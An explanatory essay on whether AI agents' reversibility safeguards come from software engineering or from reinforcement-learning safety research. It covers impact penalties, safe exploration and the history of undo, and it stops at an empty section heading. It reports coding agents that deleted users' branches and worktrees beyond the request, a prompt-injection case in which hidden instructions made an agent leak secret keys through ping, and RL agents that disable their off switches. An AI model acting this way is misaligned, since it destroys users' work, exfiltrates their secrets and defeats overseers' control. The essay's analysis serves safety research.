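# Where Language-Model Agents Got Their Reversibility Safeguards: Software Engineering or Reinforcement Learning Theory

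## What are the safeguards, and how can their origin be established?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a loop by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an email service. The result of each tool call comes back to the model as text, which it uses to produce the next call. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic describes a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the result, sometimes over dozens of calls, and notes that the agent can run any command its user could. That includes commands that destroy work. Developers limit this risk with four safeguards: undo, approval prompts, sandboxes and narrow permissions (which security engineers call least privilege).

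Two fields have some claim to having originated these safeguards. Software engineers have been building ways to reverse, confirm and confine the actions of programs for decades. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial from rewards, have studied how to stop an agent from doing lasting damage while it learns or works. Which field the safeguards came from is a historical question, separate from whether they work or whether the theory is useful.

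### One request, four safeguards

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, a version-control system, a branch is a named line of work in a project's history. Some branches are on the developer's own machine, and others are on a shared server where colleagues rely on them. The agent lists the branches on the server, matches their names against a pattern and issues a command to delete every match. The developer may have meant only the local branches. This example is adapted from a real incident log, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

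Undo reverses an action after it has happened, usually by rolling the system back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, and the user can rewind by pressing Escape twice. This would not bring back the deleted branches, because the checkpoints cover only file changes, and Anthropic says that actions on remote systems can't be checkpointed. Recovery would depend on Git and on somebody still having a copy. A similar accident at the software company Mergify shows the limits of relying on Git. In Mergify's *The day my AI agent deleted 29 git worktrees*, an engineer describes an agent that removed all his working directories in a single loop, using a flag that overrides Git's refusal to discard uncommitted changes. The branches kept everything he had committed, but he lost his half-finished features.

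An approval prompt comes earlier, pausing the agent until a person, or a model standing in for one, allows the action. A developer who saw the delete command and the list of branch names could refuse it. He could also approve it without thinking about what the clean-up would cover, as the Mergify engineer did when he answered "yeah go ahead". Increasingly, the approver is a model. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several Anthropic subscription plans have started in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's engineers say this classifier would block the branch deletion, because the request was vague and the action irreversible.

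A sandbox enforces limits on which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. If the agent's sandbox has no route to the Git server, the deletion fails, regardless of what the developer meant or approved. NVIDIA's red team points out that a check on tool calls no longer covers an action once the agent starts another program to carry it out, whereas a sandbox enforced by the operating system covers that program too. But a coding agent often needs the Git server to fetch code, and a sandbox that allows this will not, by itself, stop the agent from deleting branches there.

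Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Here the agent might have a credential that lets it read the shared branches but not delete them. However, it can be hard to work out what the task needs. A clean-up presumably requires permission to delete something, but the request doesn't specify which branches it covers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends permissions that fit the current task and change as the task does, with explicit authorization for any increase.

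### Reversible actions and side effects

Whether the deletion counts as reversible depends on the definition. Under the strict definition used in automated planning research, as *POLAR* (2026) summarizes it, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. Deleting a branch is then reversible as long as a copy survives somewhere the planner can reach. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise work in progress, classes an action as irreversible when no compensation exists or when compensating would take prohibitive resources. It also distinguishes the agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, which may be impossible to restore.

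For judging shipped agents, a reversible action is best understood as one whose effects can be removed afterwards, without unacceptable effort or harm, by someone entitled to remove them. Entitlement matters because the only copy of a deleted branch may be on a colleague's laptop, which the agent has no right to access. *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* (miclchen) gives the example of a job offer, which an employer can technically withdraw but only by losing a great deal of trust. Many actions of this sort allow at best a compensating action, a new step that offsets the old one without erasing it, as a refund offsets a charge.

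The two fields use "side effect" differently. In safety research, it means a change to the world that the task did not require. In programming, it means any change a function makes beyond returning a value, whether or not the change is wanted. If the developer meant only local branches, deleting the shared ones is a side effect in both senses, while deleting the local ones is a side effect only in the programming sense. From here on, "side effect" has the safety meaning unless the context is programming.

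### Two accounts of where the safeguards came from

On the engineering account, an agent is a new kind of untrusted process that developers handle with existing tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, makes one of the strongest technical cases for this view. An operating system runs a program behind a boundary without first establishing whether the program is malicious, and a trusted component, the reference monitor, checks every request that crosses the boundary against a policy. The paper proposes treating the model the same way. The monitor would then refuse a forbidden request whether it came from an attacker's hidden instructions, an error or a goal of the model's own.

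The paper examines eleven attacks on real agents and finds familiar failures. In one, Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains but let `ping`, a simple network test, run without it. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through the address lookups that `ping` triggers. A security engineer could recognize this flaw without knowing any machine learning theory. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) draws much the same comparison, treating the model as an untrusted user, and developers sometimes use similar terms. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says the underlying concepts "should be familiar to security leaders".

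All this shows that older security tools suit agents, but not that developers derived their safeguards from them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for what developers should do, and much of it criticizes them for not having done it. It also acknowledges that the fit is imperfect. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent's purpose comes from what the user types and can change partway through a task. The monitor enforces whatever policy it has, but someone must first decide that the policy should forbid deleting shared branches, and the paper leaves open how to check that a policy captures what the user intended.

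The safety account starts from that gap. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an office robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room is full of other things he has not thought of. The paper argues that an objective covering one aspect of the world implicitly treats everything else as unimportant. It also names safe exploration as a problem. A robot that learns by experiment should try out mopping strategies, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

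The branch deletion closely resembles this problem. The developer named a task without mentioning what else mattered, and the agent caused damage elsewhere while completing it. No attacker was involved, and the agent may well have had every permission it used. A monitor that checks only whether a request is authorized would have allowed the deletion. Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, is meant to stop it partly because it is irreversible, a property safety researchers had singled out years before anyone sold a coding agent. On this account, people who had identified the problem also went on to build companies whose products address it. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, both at Google Brain in 2016, later helped found Anthropic, and their co-author John Schulman was at OpenAI.

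The form of the safeguards is hard to reconcile with an origin in reinforcement learning theory. To prevent side effects, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests penalizing change to the environment, penalizing the agent's influence over it, or making the agent uncertain about its own reward. All three change the agent's objective, whereas a sandbox leaves it unchanged. miclchen compares database transactions and Git with impact penalties, and distinguishes training an agent to prefer reversible actions from building its surroundings so that irreversible actions are impossible or need explicit permission.

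### What counts as evidence of descent

Researchers and practitioners have had a similar dispute over whether software engineering research, in industry as well as in universities, shaped the tools that working programmers use. Osterweil, Ghezzi and colleagues investigated this question in *The Impact Project*. *Does Software Engineering Research have Impact on Software Engineering Practice?*, by Wolf, describes the method, which was to start from a practice and trace it backward through citations, implementations, uses of a concept, movements of people and inclusion of code. The same method suits agent safeguards, though these links vary greatly in strength.

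The best evidence of a safeguard's origin is the developer's own statement that it was borrowed. *Parallax* (2026), a research design for agents, requires the system to save enough state for a rollback before any destructive action, and it names database transaction logs and filesystem journaling as the precedent. That largely settles the question for that design. Company statements need more careful interpretation. OpenAI's remark about familiar concepts, for instance, appears in a guide written for security chiefs. It reflects what those readers already know, which may or may not be where OpenAI's engineers got their ideas. A developer's silence about sources is even harder to interpret. Wolf observes that vendors have reasons not to share credit and researchers have reasons to claim it. Vendors readily acknowledge using a published algorithm or piece of code, but they tend to regard concepts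 as "engineering common sense". A product manager who had absorbed the idea of avoiding side effects from a safety paper might never think to say so.

Citations show that an author knew of a work, or at least wanted to appear to. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agent actions by reversibility, cites both a reinforcement learning paper on penalizing side effects and a system that borrows its recovery method from databases. We can't tell from the reference list alone which of them shaped the classification. A citation attached to a specific piece of advice is better evidence of where that advice came from. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) includes such a citation for its suggestion that agents lean toward the least disruptive actions that still achieve the goal. A missing citation proves little either way, because authors stop citing ideas that have become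 common knowledge. The sociologist Robert Merton called this obliteration by incorporation.

A safeguard's mechanism is also evidence of its origin, especially if the mechanism is unusual. Copying a file before changing it is weak evidence because any competent engineer would think of it. The saga is more distinctive. It is a database technique from 1987 for long jobs, in which each step has a compensating action and a failure triggers those actions in reverse order. *POLAR* describes an agent system called SagaLLM that does the same thing and keeps the name. The absence of a mechanism is also informative. The reinforcement learning work is characterized by the impact measure, a formula that scores how much an agent's action changes the world and penalizes its reward accordingly. A product without such a score does not use this method, although its designers may still have had the concept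 in mind.

Vocabulary is the easiest evidence to find and the least reliable. When a document on AI safety priorities uses the term "least privilege", its writers have evidently been reading security engineers or writing for them. OpenAI and Anthropic both speak of an agent's "blast radius", the operations engineer's phrase for how much damage an action can do if it goes wrong. But words move between fields faster than methods do, and one word can name two different things, as "side effect" does.

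The movement of people deserves more weight than it usually gets. In the history of middleware, the software that lets programs on different machines work together, Wolf reports that people changing jobs carried ideas into products more successfully than anything else did. Bruce Nelson worked out remote procedure calls, a way for a program on one machine to run a routine on another, in his doctoral thesis, then moved to the research centre Xerox PARC, where he co-wrote the definitive paper on them. The careers of Amodei, Olah and Schulman make it possible that ideas about side effects reached products in a similar way. Establishing this would require connecting one of them, or somebody they taught or hired, to the design of a particular safeguard. Showing that one of them founded the company that built it would not be enough.

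Finally, dates can rule out a claim of descent but can't establish one. An idea from 2016 cannot be the source of a practice from 1987, but an earlier idea is an ancestor only if someone who built the later thing got it from there, directly or through others. This applies to the engineering account as much as to the safety account. Databases had rollback long before agents existed, but that does not show that a given agent's rewind button came from databases. Wolf puts the delay between first publication and widespread availability in products at 15 to 20 years for middleware. A lag that long would favour the older engineering ideas, but the figure is a poor guide here because coding agents have developed much faster than middleware did.

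That leaves parallel invention, in which two fields reach the same idea separately. Wolf's summary is that "a good idea is had more than once". Conditions here favored it, because anyone who builds a system that acts by itself will eventually notice that some mistakes can't be undone. Similar ideas with different mechanisms and vocabulary, and no person or citation connecting them, would suggest parallel invention. The four safeguards may also have different origins, since undo could have come from one place and asking before irreversible actions from another.

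### The terms of reinforcement learning

To judge whether a safeguard works the same way as a reinforcement learning mechanism, the reader must understand that mechanism, and five terms are enough to follow it. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as where a robot and a box are and whether a vase is whole. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as take a step forward. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

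The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Researchers usually write it as $Q$:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $\pi$ the policy, and $r_0, r_1, r_2$ the rewards at successive steps. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over any randomness, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

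In the robot example, suppose delivering the box earns a reward of 1, nothing else earns a reward, and the discount is 0.9. The straight route through the vase takes three moves. The reward arrives on the third, so the first move is worth $0.9^2$, or 0.81. The route around the vase takes five moves, so its first move is worth $0.9^4$, about 0.66. A well-trained robot therefore breaks the vase. The state includes the broken vase, but no term in the sum of discounted rewards depends on it. An impact measure is an attempt to add a term that does.

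## What did impact-measure and safe-exploration research propose?

The idea of making an agent itself avoid side effects predates the reinforcement learning work on it. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) applied it to planning software, which receives a goal and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves it. In one example, which resembles a recent incident report, a user tells a "softbot" (software robot) to bring disk use below 90 percent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up to tape.

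Weld and Etzioni gave the planner two kinds of rule. A `dont-disturb` rule names a condition that no action may make false, for example that every document still exists or has a copy on tape. It forbids only new violations, so if a rule protects the privacy of some files and one is already public, the agent may leave it public. A `restore` rule lets the agent break the condition while it works, but the agent should make it true again by the end, as when it unpacks compressed files to search them and then compresses them again. The `dont-disturb` rules override the user's orders, and the user's orders override the `restore` rules.

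The planner enforces `dont-disturb` while it builds the plan, checking each effect of an action against each rule before adding the action. Deleting `paper.tex` would break the backup rule, so the planner must either drop the deletion or first add a step that copies the file to tape. The check is fast because its running time grows only with the number of effects and the length of the rule. For `restore`, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then goes through its actions and adds clean-up steps where it can. This can fail if the plan already contains a step whose effects no clean-up step can reverse. Weld and Etzioni never encountered this failure in the cases they tried. They thought this was partly because most software actions have an inverse.

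This resembles the permission rules on a present-day coding agent more than the reinforcement learning work that followed. Weld and Etzioni considered scoring every state of the world but rejected the idea because an agent looking for the best plan may have to examine all of them. They also mention that many computers already displayed the message "Do you really want to delete all your files?", so on that point, at least, AI researchers were learning from everyday software.

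Their planner needed complete and correct information about the starting state and actions with predictable effects, and it assumed that nobody else changed anything. Somebody also had to write the rules. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) later objected in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that writing such constraints by hand is laborious and brittle, and unlikely to generalize.

### From rules to penalties

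A designer who can't list everything that should stay undisturbed could instead penalize all change. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues first considered a penalty on the distance between the present state and the initial one. They explained that this fails because the agent would resist every change, including natural changes and those made by other people. The distance also depends on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan could count as constant or as constantly changing. It might be better to compare the present state with what would have happened if the agent had been passive. But doing nothing is not always passive, since a person carrying a heavy box would drop it if they suddenly stopped all effort.

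Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing the agent's influence over the world, as measured by a quantity from information theory called empowerment, but found that this gave odd results. A button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only one bit of influence, because the agent can either press it or not. An agent with this penalty might even destroy a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later. They presented all of these ideas as starting points and ran no experiments, but suggested one in a toy world with a block to move and many vases in the way.

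Leike and colleagues published a small test of this kind the following year. In a gridworld, a simulated room of square cells, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can push the box but not pull it. On the shortest route, it pushes the box down into a corner, where the box is stuck permanently. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and could later push it back. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and each step loses 1. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test, counts 45 points for the short route and 43 for the longer one. A second score, hidden from the agent, deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall, so the short route is really worth 35 and the longer one still 43.

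Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each of 20 runs. Both learned to collect the visible reward regardless of whether the box could be moved back. The researchers had expected this, because neither algorithm has a mechanism for avoiding irreversible moves of the box. They wanted a method that would pass without being tailored to this one room, such as a general bias toward reversible actions.

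### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed such a method. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, the state with which the designer compares it. The function $d$ measures how far the two differ, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much the difference costs. For $d$, Krakovna and colleagues used the average loss in how easily the agent can reach every state in the world:

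$$d(x;b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\max\{0,\;R(b;y)-R(x;y)\}$$

$x$ is the agent's current state, $b$ is the baseline and $N$ is the number of states in the world. $R(x;y)$ is the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It equals 1 if the agent is already at $y$, shrinks with each step needed to reach $y$, and equals 0 if the agent can never get there. The bracket compares how reachable $y$ would be from the baseline with how reachable it is now. Taking the maximum with 0 counts only losses, so making a new state reachable does not offset the loss of an old one. Dividing the sum over every state $y$ by $N$ gives the average loss.

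A room with four states is enough to show the arithmetic. The robot is either at the start or at the goal, and the vase is either whole or broken. Treat each route as a single action and leave out discounting, so that $R$ is 1 if the robot can get to a state at all and 0 if it can't. From the start, with the vase whole, the robot can reach all four states. After taking the shortcut it stands at the goal beside a broken vase. It can still walk back to the start, but both of the states with a whole vase are now out of reach. If the baseline is to have done nothing, the penalty is

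$$d=\frac{1+1+0+0}{4}=0.5$$

Going around the vase leaves all four states reachable and costs nothing. Now suppose the two routes earn what they earn in the box test, 45 for the shortcut and 43 for the longer way, and that the episode ends at the goal, so that the agent pays the penalty once. The agent takes the longer route when

$$45-0.5\beta<43,\qquad\text{that is, when }\beta>4.$$

At exactly 4 it is indifferent. If the shortcut saved 20 points instead of 2, the weight would have to exceed 40.

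A very large weight could deter the agent from useful tasks that have irreversible effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose the omelette is worth 50 points and breaking the eggs puts half of the states out of reach. At any weight above 100, the agent would do better not to cook. A designer who wants the same agent to spare the vase and make the omelette needs a weight between 4 and 100, but in a real setting would not have exact figures for calculating that range.

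Averaging over all states also avoids a fault in a simpler measure, which is based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. That measure gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. It also fails the box test. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can push it back, but it ends up on the other side of the box, so it never recovers the exact starting state. Both routes therefore incur the full penalty, and the agent has no reason to take the longer one. Relative reachability gives the shorter route a larger penalty because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

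Krakovna and colleagues tested this over 20 runs with a simple learner that kept its value estimates in a table. On a scale where 0 means the box ends up in the corner and 1 means the agent takes the safe route, agents with no penalty or with the simpler measure scored 0, while an agent with relative reachability scored close to 1. However, the researchers tried eight values of the weight $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 and picked the one with the best hidden score. The experiment showed that a good weight existed, but the method is meant to help designers who don't have the hidden score, and they would need another way to find a good weight.

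### The choice of baseline

In the four-state room, only the robot ever moves, so the starting state and the state that would have followed from doing nothing are the same baseline. When other people are around, the two can differ. A starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for every difference from the starting state, whoever caused it. If a colleague moves a chair, the penalty rises although the robot did nothing, and it falls again if the robot puts the chair back. The robot therefore has an incentive to undo what the colleague did. Restoring a shared computer system to an old checkpoint raises the same difficulty, since it erases whatever other people have done since.

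An agent with a reachability penalty gains by preventing irreversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld to detect this behavior, set in a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability took the dish off the belt and scored 0, where 1 meant leaving the customer alone. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the safety measure made matters worse here. With a do-nothing baseline, the scores were near 1, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

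The do-nothing baseline has its own failure, which the same researchers call offsetting. In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays whole. Agents with some versions of the penalty took the vase off, collected the points, and then put the vase back on the belt.

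A baseline that restarts at every step avoids this. It compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by breaking it afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues took this stepwise baseline from work by Turner, then added a correction for delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks only later, and by then the breakage is already part of the next baseline. The penalty therefore has to compare two simulated futures, one following the action and one following inaction. This comparison still misses some damage when inaction would be disastrous. If an agent driving along a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee on the seats adds no penalty.

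### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured impact by what the agent could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real one. The agent is not supposed to pursue them. It keeps track of how well it could do so, and the penalty adds up how much an action changes that:

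$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the action's value as defined earlier, but for auxiliary goal $i$ and with the agent pursuing that goal as well as possible afterwards. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for a no-op, the action of doing nothing. The vertical bars take the size of the difference, whether it is a gain or a loss. The agent then learns from an adjusted reward:

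$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R$ is the reward for the real task, and the weight $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$ above. The denominator is what the agent could achieve across all the auxiliary goals if it did nothing now. Dividing by it keeps the penalty from depending on the units the designer used for those goals.

In the four-state room, suppose each state has an auxiliary goal of reaching it, worth 1. Doing nothing keeps all four goals achievable, so the denominator is 4. The shortcut rules out two of them, so the penalty is again 2/4, or 0.5. Turner and colleagues treat relative reachability as a special case of their measure. They also claimed that the designer hardly has to think about the auxiliary goals. Damage to a factory's equipment interferes with almost anything someone might want to do there, including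 what the designer wanted but failed to specify. A penalty based on random goals should therefore reflect the damage. In their gridworlds, five random goals were enough.

The penalty counts gains in what an agent can achieve as well as losses, to discourage the agent from preventing its own shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve. A penalty that counted only losses would not apply to that increase.

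Turner and colleagues tried the method in five gridworlds. The dangers were a box that could end up in a corner, a person pacing back and forth, an off switch, a vase on a belt, and a pallet moving toward a person whom the agent should leave alone. The agent had 30 random auxiliary goals by default and trained for 6,000 episodes. The version that learned without a model of the world failed the off-switch test because its penalty compared each action with doing nothing for just one step. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 point per step, with the researchers' discount of 0.996. Disabling the switch secures 250 points. But if the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so it loses only 1 point by waiting, and the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 instead of 250. Comparing longer simulated futures corrects this, but the agent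 needs a model to simulate them.

The agent also never finished if the weight $\lambda$ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of the auxiliary goals. The penalty then equalled the denominator, so the reward for finishing was $1-\lambda$. Turner and colleagues suggested using this limit by starting with a heavy weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, a method that doesn't require a hidden score. How to set the weight was still an open question in 2026, when *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposed adjusting it while the agent is running.

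*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020), which OpenAI later cited in its guidance on agents, reworked the same intuition. It assumes that the current task will not be the last, and gives the agent an extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. If the next task in the four-state room is equally likely to be reaching any of the four states, the shortcut cuts the robot's chance of being able to do it from 1 to 1/2. On its own, this reward would bring back the sushi problem, because the agent would try to stop other people from making future tasks impossible. The method therefore counts only tasks that would still have been possible under a default course of action, such as doing nothing. In the restaurant, serving the dish later would not count, because the customer would have eaten it by then. This version is appealing because a person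 could apply the same reasoning without a formula, by leaving things so that whoever comes next can still do their work.

### Larger worlds

Every result described so far comes from rooms with at most a few dozen squares. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbors they have. One careless move can set off a chain of changes across the board. The paper concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both needed more research before anyone could use them in large worlds that change by themselves.

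Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the penalty in SafeLife, which by their count has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. That is too many to list, and random goals defined over raw images would take far too long to learn, so they used one auxiliary goal instead. For 100,000 steps the agent moved at random while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this arbitrary reward before it began learning its real task with the penalty in place.

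The tasks were to build gray cell patterns in marked areas or to remove red cells. The researchers scored side effects by how much the agent disturbed green patterns unrelated to the task. They compared the results with those of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

| SafeLife task | Side effects relative to PPO | Task reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
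| Building, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Building, many green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are good but uneven results for a penalty that contains no information about green patterns. Turner and colleagues also trained an agent with a cruder penalty, based roughly on the distance between the current board and the starting one, an idea that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had rejected. This agent caused fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation in the two harder static cases, removing red cells and building among many green patterns, though it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it moved erratically and usually earned nothing. The baseline problem had occurred in practice, in the only task where something other than the agent changed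 the board.

The test had limits that matter for product use. In the main comparison, the researchers evaluated the agents on the same boards they had trained on, usually eight at a time. When they increased the number of boards, side effects tended to increase too, though they stayed below PPO's. With a high enough penalty weight, the agent stopped moving. The penalty shaped only what the agent eventually learned to do, so the agent could still make serious mistakes while learning.

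*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) likewise describes the earlier methods as real progress that had mostly stayed within gridworlds simple enough to solve with a table of values. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) returned to gridworlds to evaluate attainable utility preservation, because a computer could calculate the exact best behavior only there. SafeLife was far too large for this calculation.

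### Learning without getting stuck

Safe-exploration researchers worked on the mistakes an agent makes while learning. Many reinforcement learning algorithms are guaranteed to explore well, but the guarantee usually assumes ergodicity, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Physical machines break, so the assumption fails for them. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) replaces the assumption with a requirement that the agent explore only by following policies from which it can, with high probability, return. Among those policies, the agent chooses the one it expects to learn the most from.

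They tested this on a problem of exploring Martian terrain, where a rover is lost if it drives somewhere it can't leave, and reported that their method explored better than classical methods. Their algorithm searches only some of the safe policies, so it may miss the best one. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers a similar guarantee with less computation, again using a rover on an unknown map. The rover starts from a set of places known to be safe and cautiously expands it.

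Amodei and colleagues noted that engineers often skip such methods and program a safe response by hand. For example, if a robot helicopter gets too close to the ground, a fixed routine takes over and gains altitude. They thought this worked well when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them. One alternative they listed was checking potentially unsafe actions with a person, which is effectively an approval prompt. They offered no design for one, but they warned that the agent might act too often or too fast for a person to keep up, so it would need to judge for itself which actions were risky enough to ask about.

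Another of the 2017 gridworlds showed that standard algorithms were far from exploring safely. In it, a robot has to cross an island without touching the water. Leike and colleagues gave the robot its distance from the water at every step. A2C and Rainbow both learned the way to the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning, because neither algorithm made use of the distance.

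A robot that practices a task in the real world needs somebody to put everything back between attempts. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) had the agent learn to do this itself. It learns one policy for the task and another, the reset policy, for getting back to where it started. Learning the reset policy also produces a value function, which estimates how likely the agent is to get back from a given state. When the task policy is about to take an action that would push this estimate too low, the agent stops and the reset policy takes over. Eysenbach and colleagues reported far fewer manual resets and fewer actions that led to states the agent couldn't get back from.

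The result resembles an undo button, but there is no saved copy of the earlier state, so the robot has to get back by acting in the world, if it can. Because the robot returns to the starting state, the method also has the sushi problem, which Krakovna and colleagues pointed out for this whole family of methods.

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) dropped the reset policy and had the agent learn by watching which changes are reversible. As *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes the method, a classifier sees pairs of states that occurred within a certain number of steps of each other, and learns to predict whether a change from one to the other is likelier than the reverse. Vases are whole before they are broken and never after, so the classifier should learn that breaking a vase is irreversible. But a door is open before it is closed about as often as after, so closing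 it should be classed as reversible. Nobody has to label anything as dangerous. The agent can then avoid actions whose estimated reversibility falls below a threshold.

*When to Ask for Help* uses a similar classifier to have a robot call for a person when it seems to be in a state it can't leave. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that the fixed time window used by Grinsztajn and co-authors misses changes that take longer to reverse, and that their single threshold for every situation needs retuning in each new environment. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that learn without resets.

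### What each method has to know

All of these methods require information about the agent's world, but the amount varies greatly. Relative reachability requires the most. Its exact form compares every state with every other, so a world with a billion states has a billion billion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues said this was not practical beyond gridworlds and suggested computing the measure over a set of representative states.

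| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Rules against disturbing and for restoring | Hand-written conditions, a complete description of the starting state, and a full list of every action's effects |
| Relative reachability | How easily the agent can get from each state to every other, a simulator for the results of doing nothing, and a penalty weight |
| Attainable utility preservation | A harmless way of doing nothing, learned values for the auxiliary goals, and a penalty weight |
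| Future tasks | A set of possible later tasks and a default course of action |
| Exploration with guaranteed return | A model, possibly uncertain, of which states lead to which |
| Learned reset policy | A starting condition to return to, and enough practice to learn the way back |
| Learned reversibility estimate | Recorded sequences of states, a time window and a threshold |

None of the learned or calculated measures includes information about what people care about unless a designer adds it. Relative reachability weights every state equally, so losing the only copy of a colleague's work counts the same as losing a file nobody will open again, if both put the same number of states out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues recognized this and proposed using human feedback to learn which states should have more weight. That would make the penalty more sensible but also bring back some of the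 human judgment that a general measure of impact was supposed to make unnecessary.

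## Where did undo, checkpoints and rollback come from?

A program that records its changes can reverse them without measuring how much they mattered. Programmers had working versions of this by the early 1970s. Database designers developed a form of it for jobs that involve several parties, and researchers who studied server failures developed another for whole machines. Today's coding agents reuse some of these mechanisms directly.

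### Undo at the keyboard

Teitelman (1972), in *Automated programmering*, set out to automate, or at least ease, everything a programmer does besides writing programs, including making tentative changes, undoing them and recovering from mistakes. The resulting "programmer's assistant" became part of Interlisp, a Lisp programming environment. It passed the user's commands on to the system and recorded them, so the user could later repeat or undo them.

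Xerox PARC's Interlisp manual gives an example of undo in a chapter called *The Programmer's Assistant*. The user sets a variable named FOO to 5, then to 10, and types UNDO, which sets FOO back to 5. The assistant can do this because it keeps a history list, where each entry holds a command, its result and, if needed, its side effects. According to the manual, when a command in the Interlisp editor alters a structure, it records every pointer it changes (a pointer is the address of a piece of data) along with the original contents. UNDO goes through that list and restores the original contents.

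Prakash and Knister (1992) named Interlisp as one of the early systems with undo. By 1992, most Macintosh and Windows applications could reverse at least the last operation. Archer, Conway and Schneider had published a model of how undo should work in 1984, which *Reflections on Undo* calls one of the most influential. It keeps three lists: everything the user has done, the actions now in force, and the undone actions the user could still reapply. If a writer types three sentences and undoes the last, two sentences are in force and one can be reapplied.

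*Reflections on Undo* also found that undo worked so differently across applications that it had no common definition, which confused users. One cause was that undo exposes the units in which a program records changes, so a user who thinks in sentences may find that the program has been recording keystrokes. Coding agents have a version of this problem, because their undo often depends on which tool made a change.

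### Transactions and sagas

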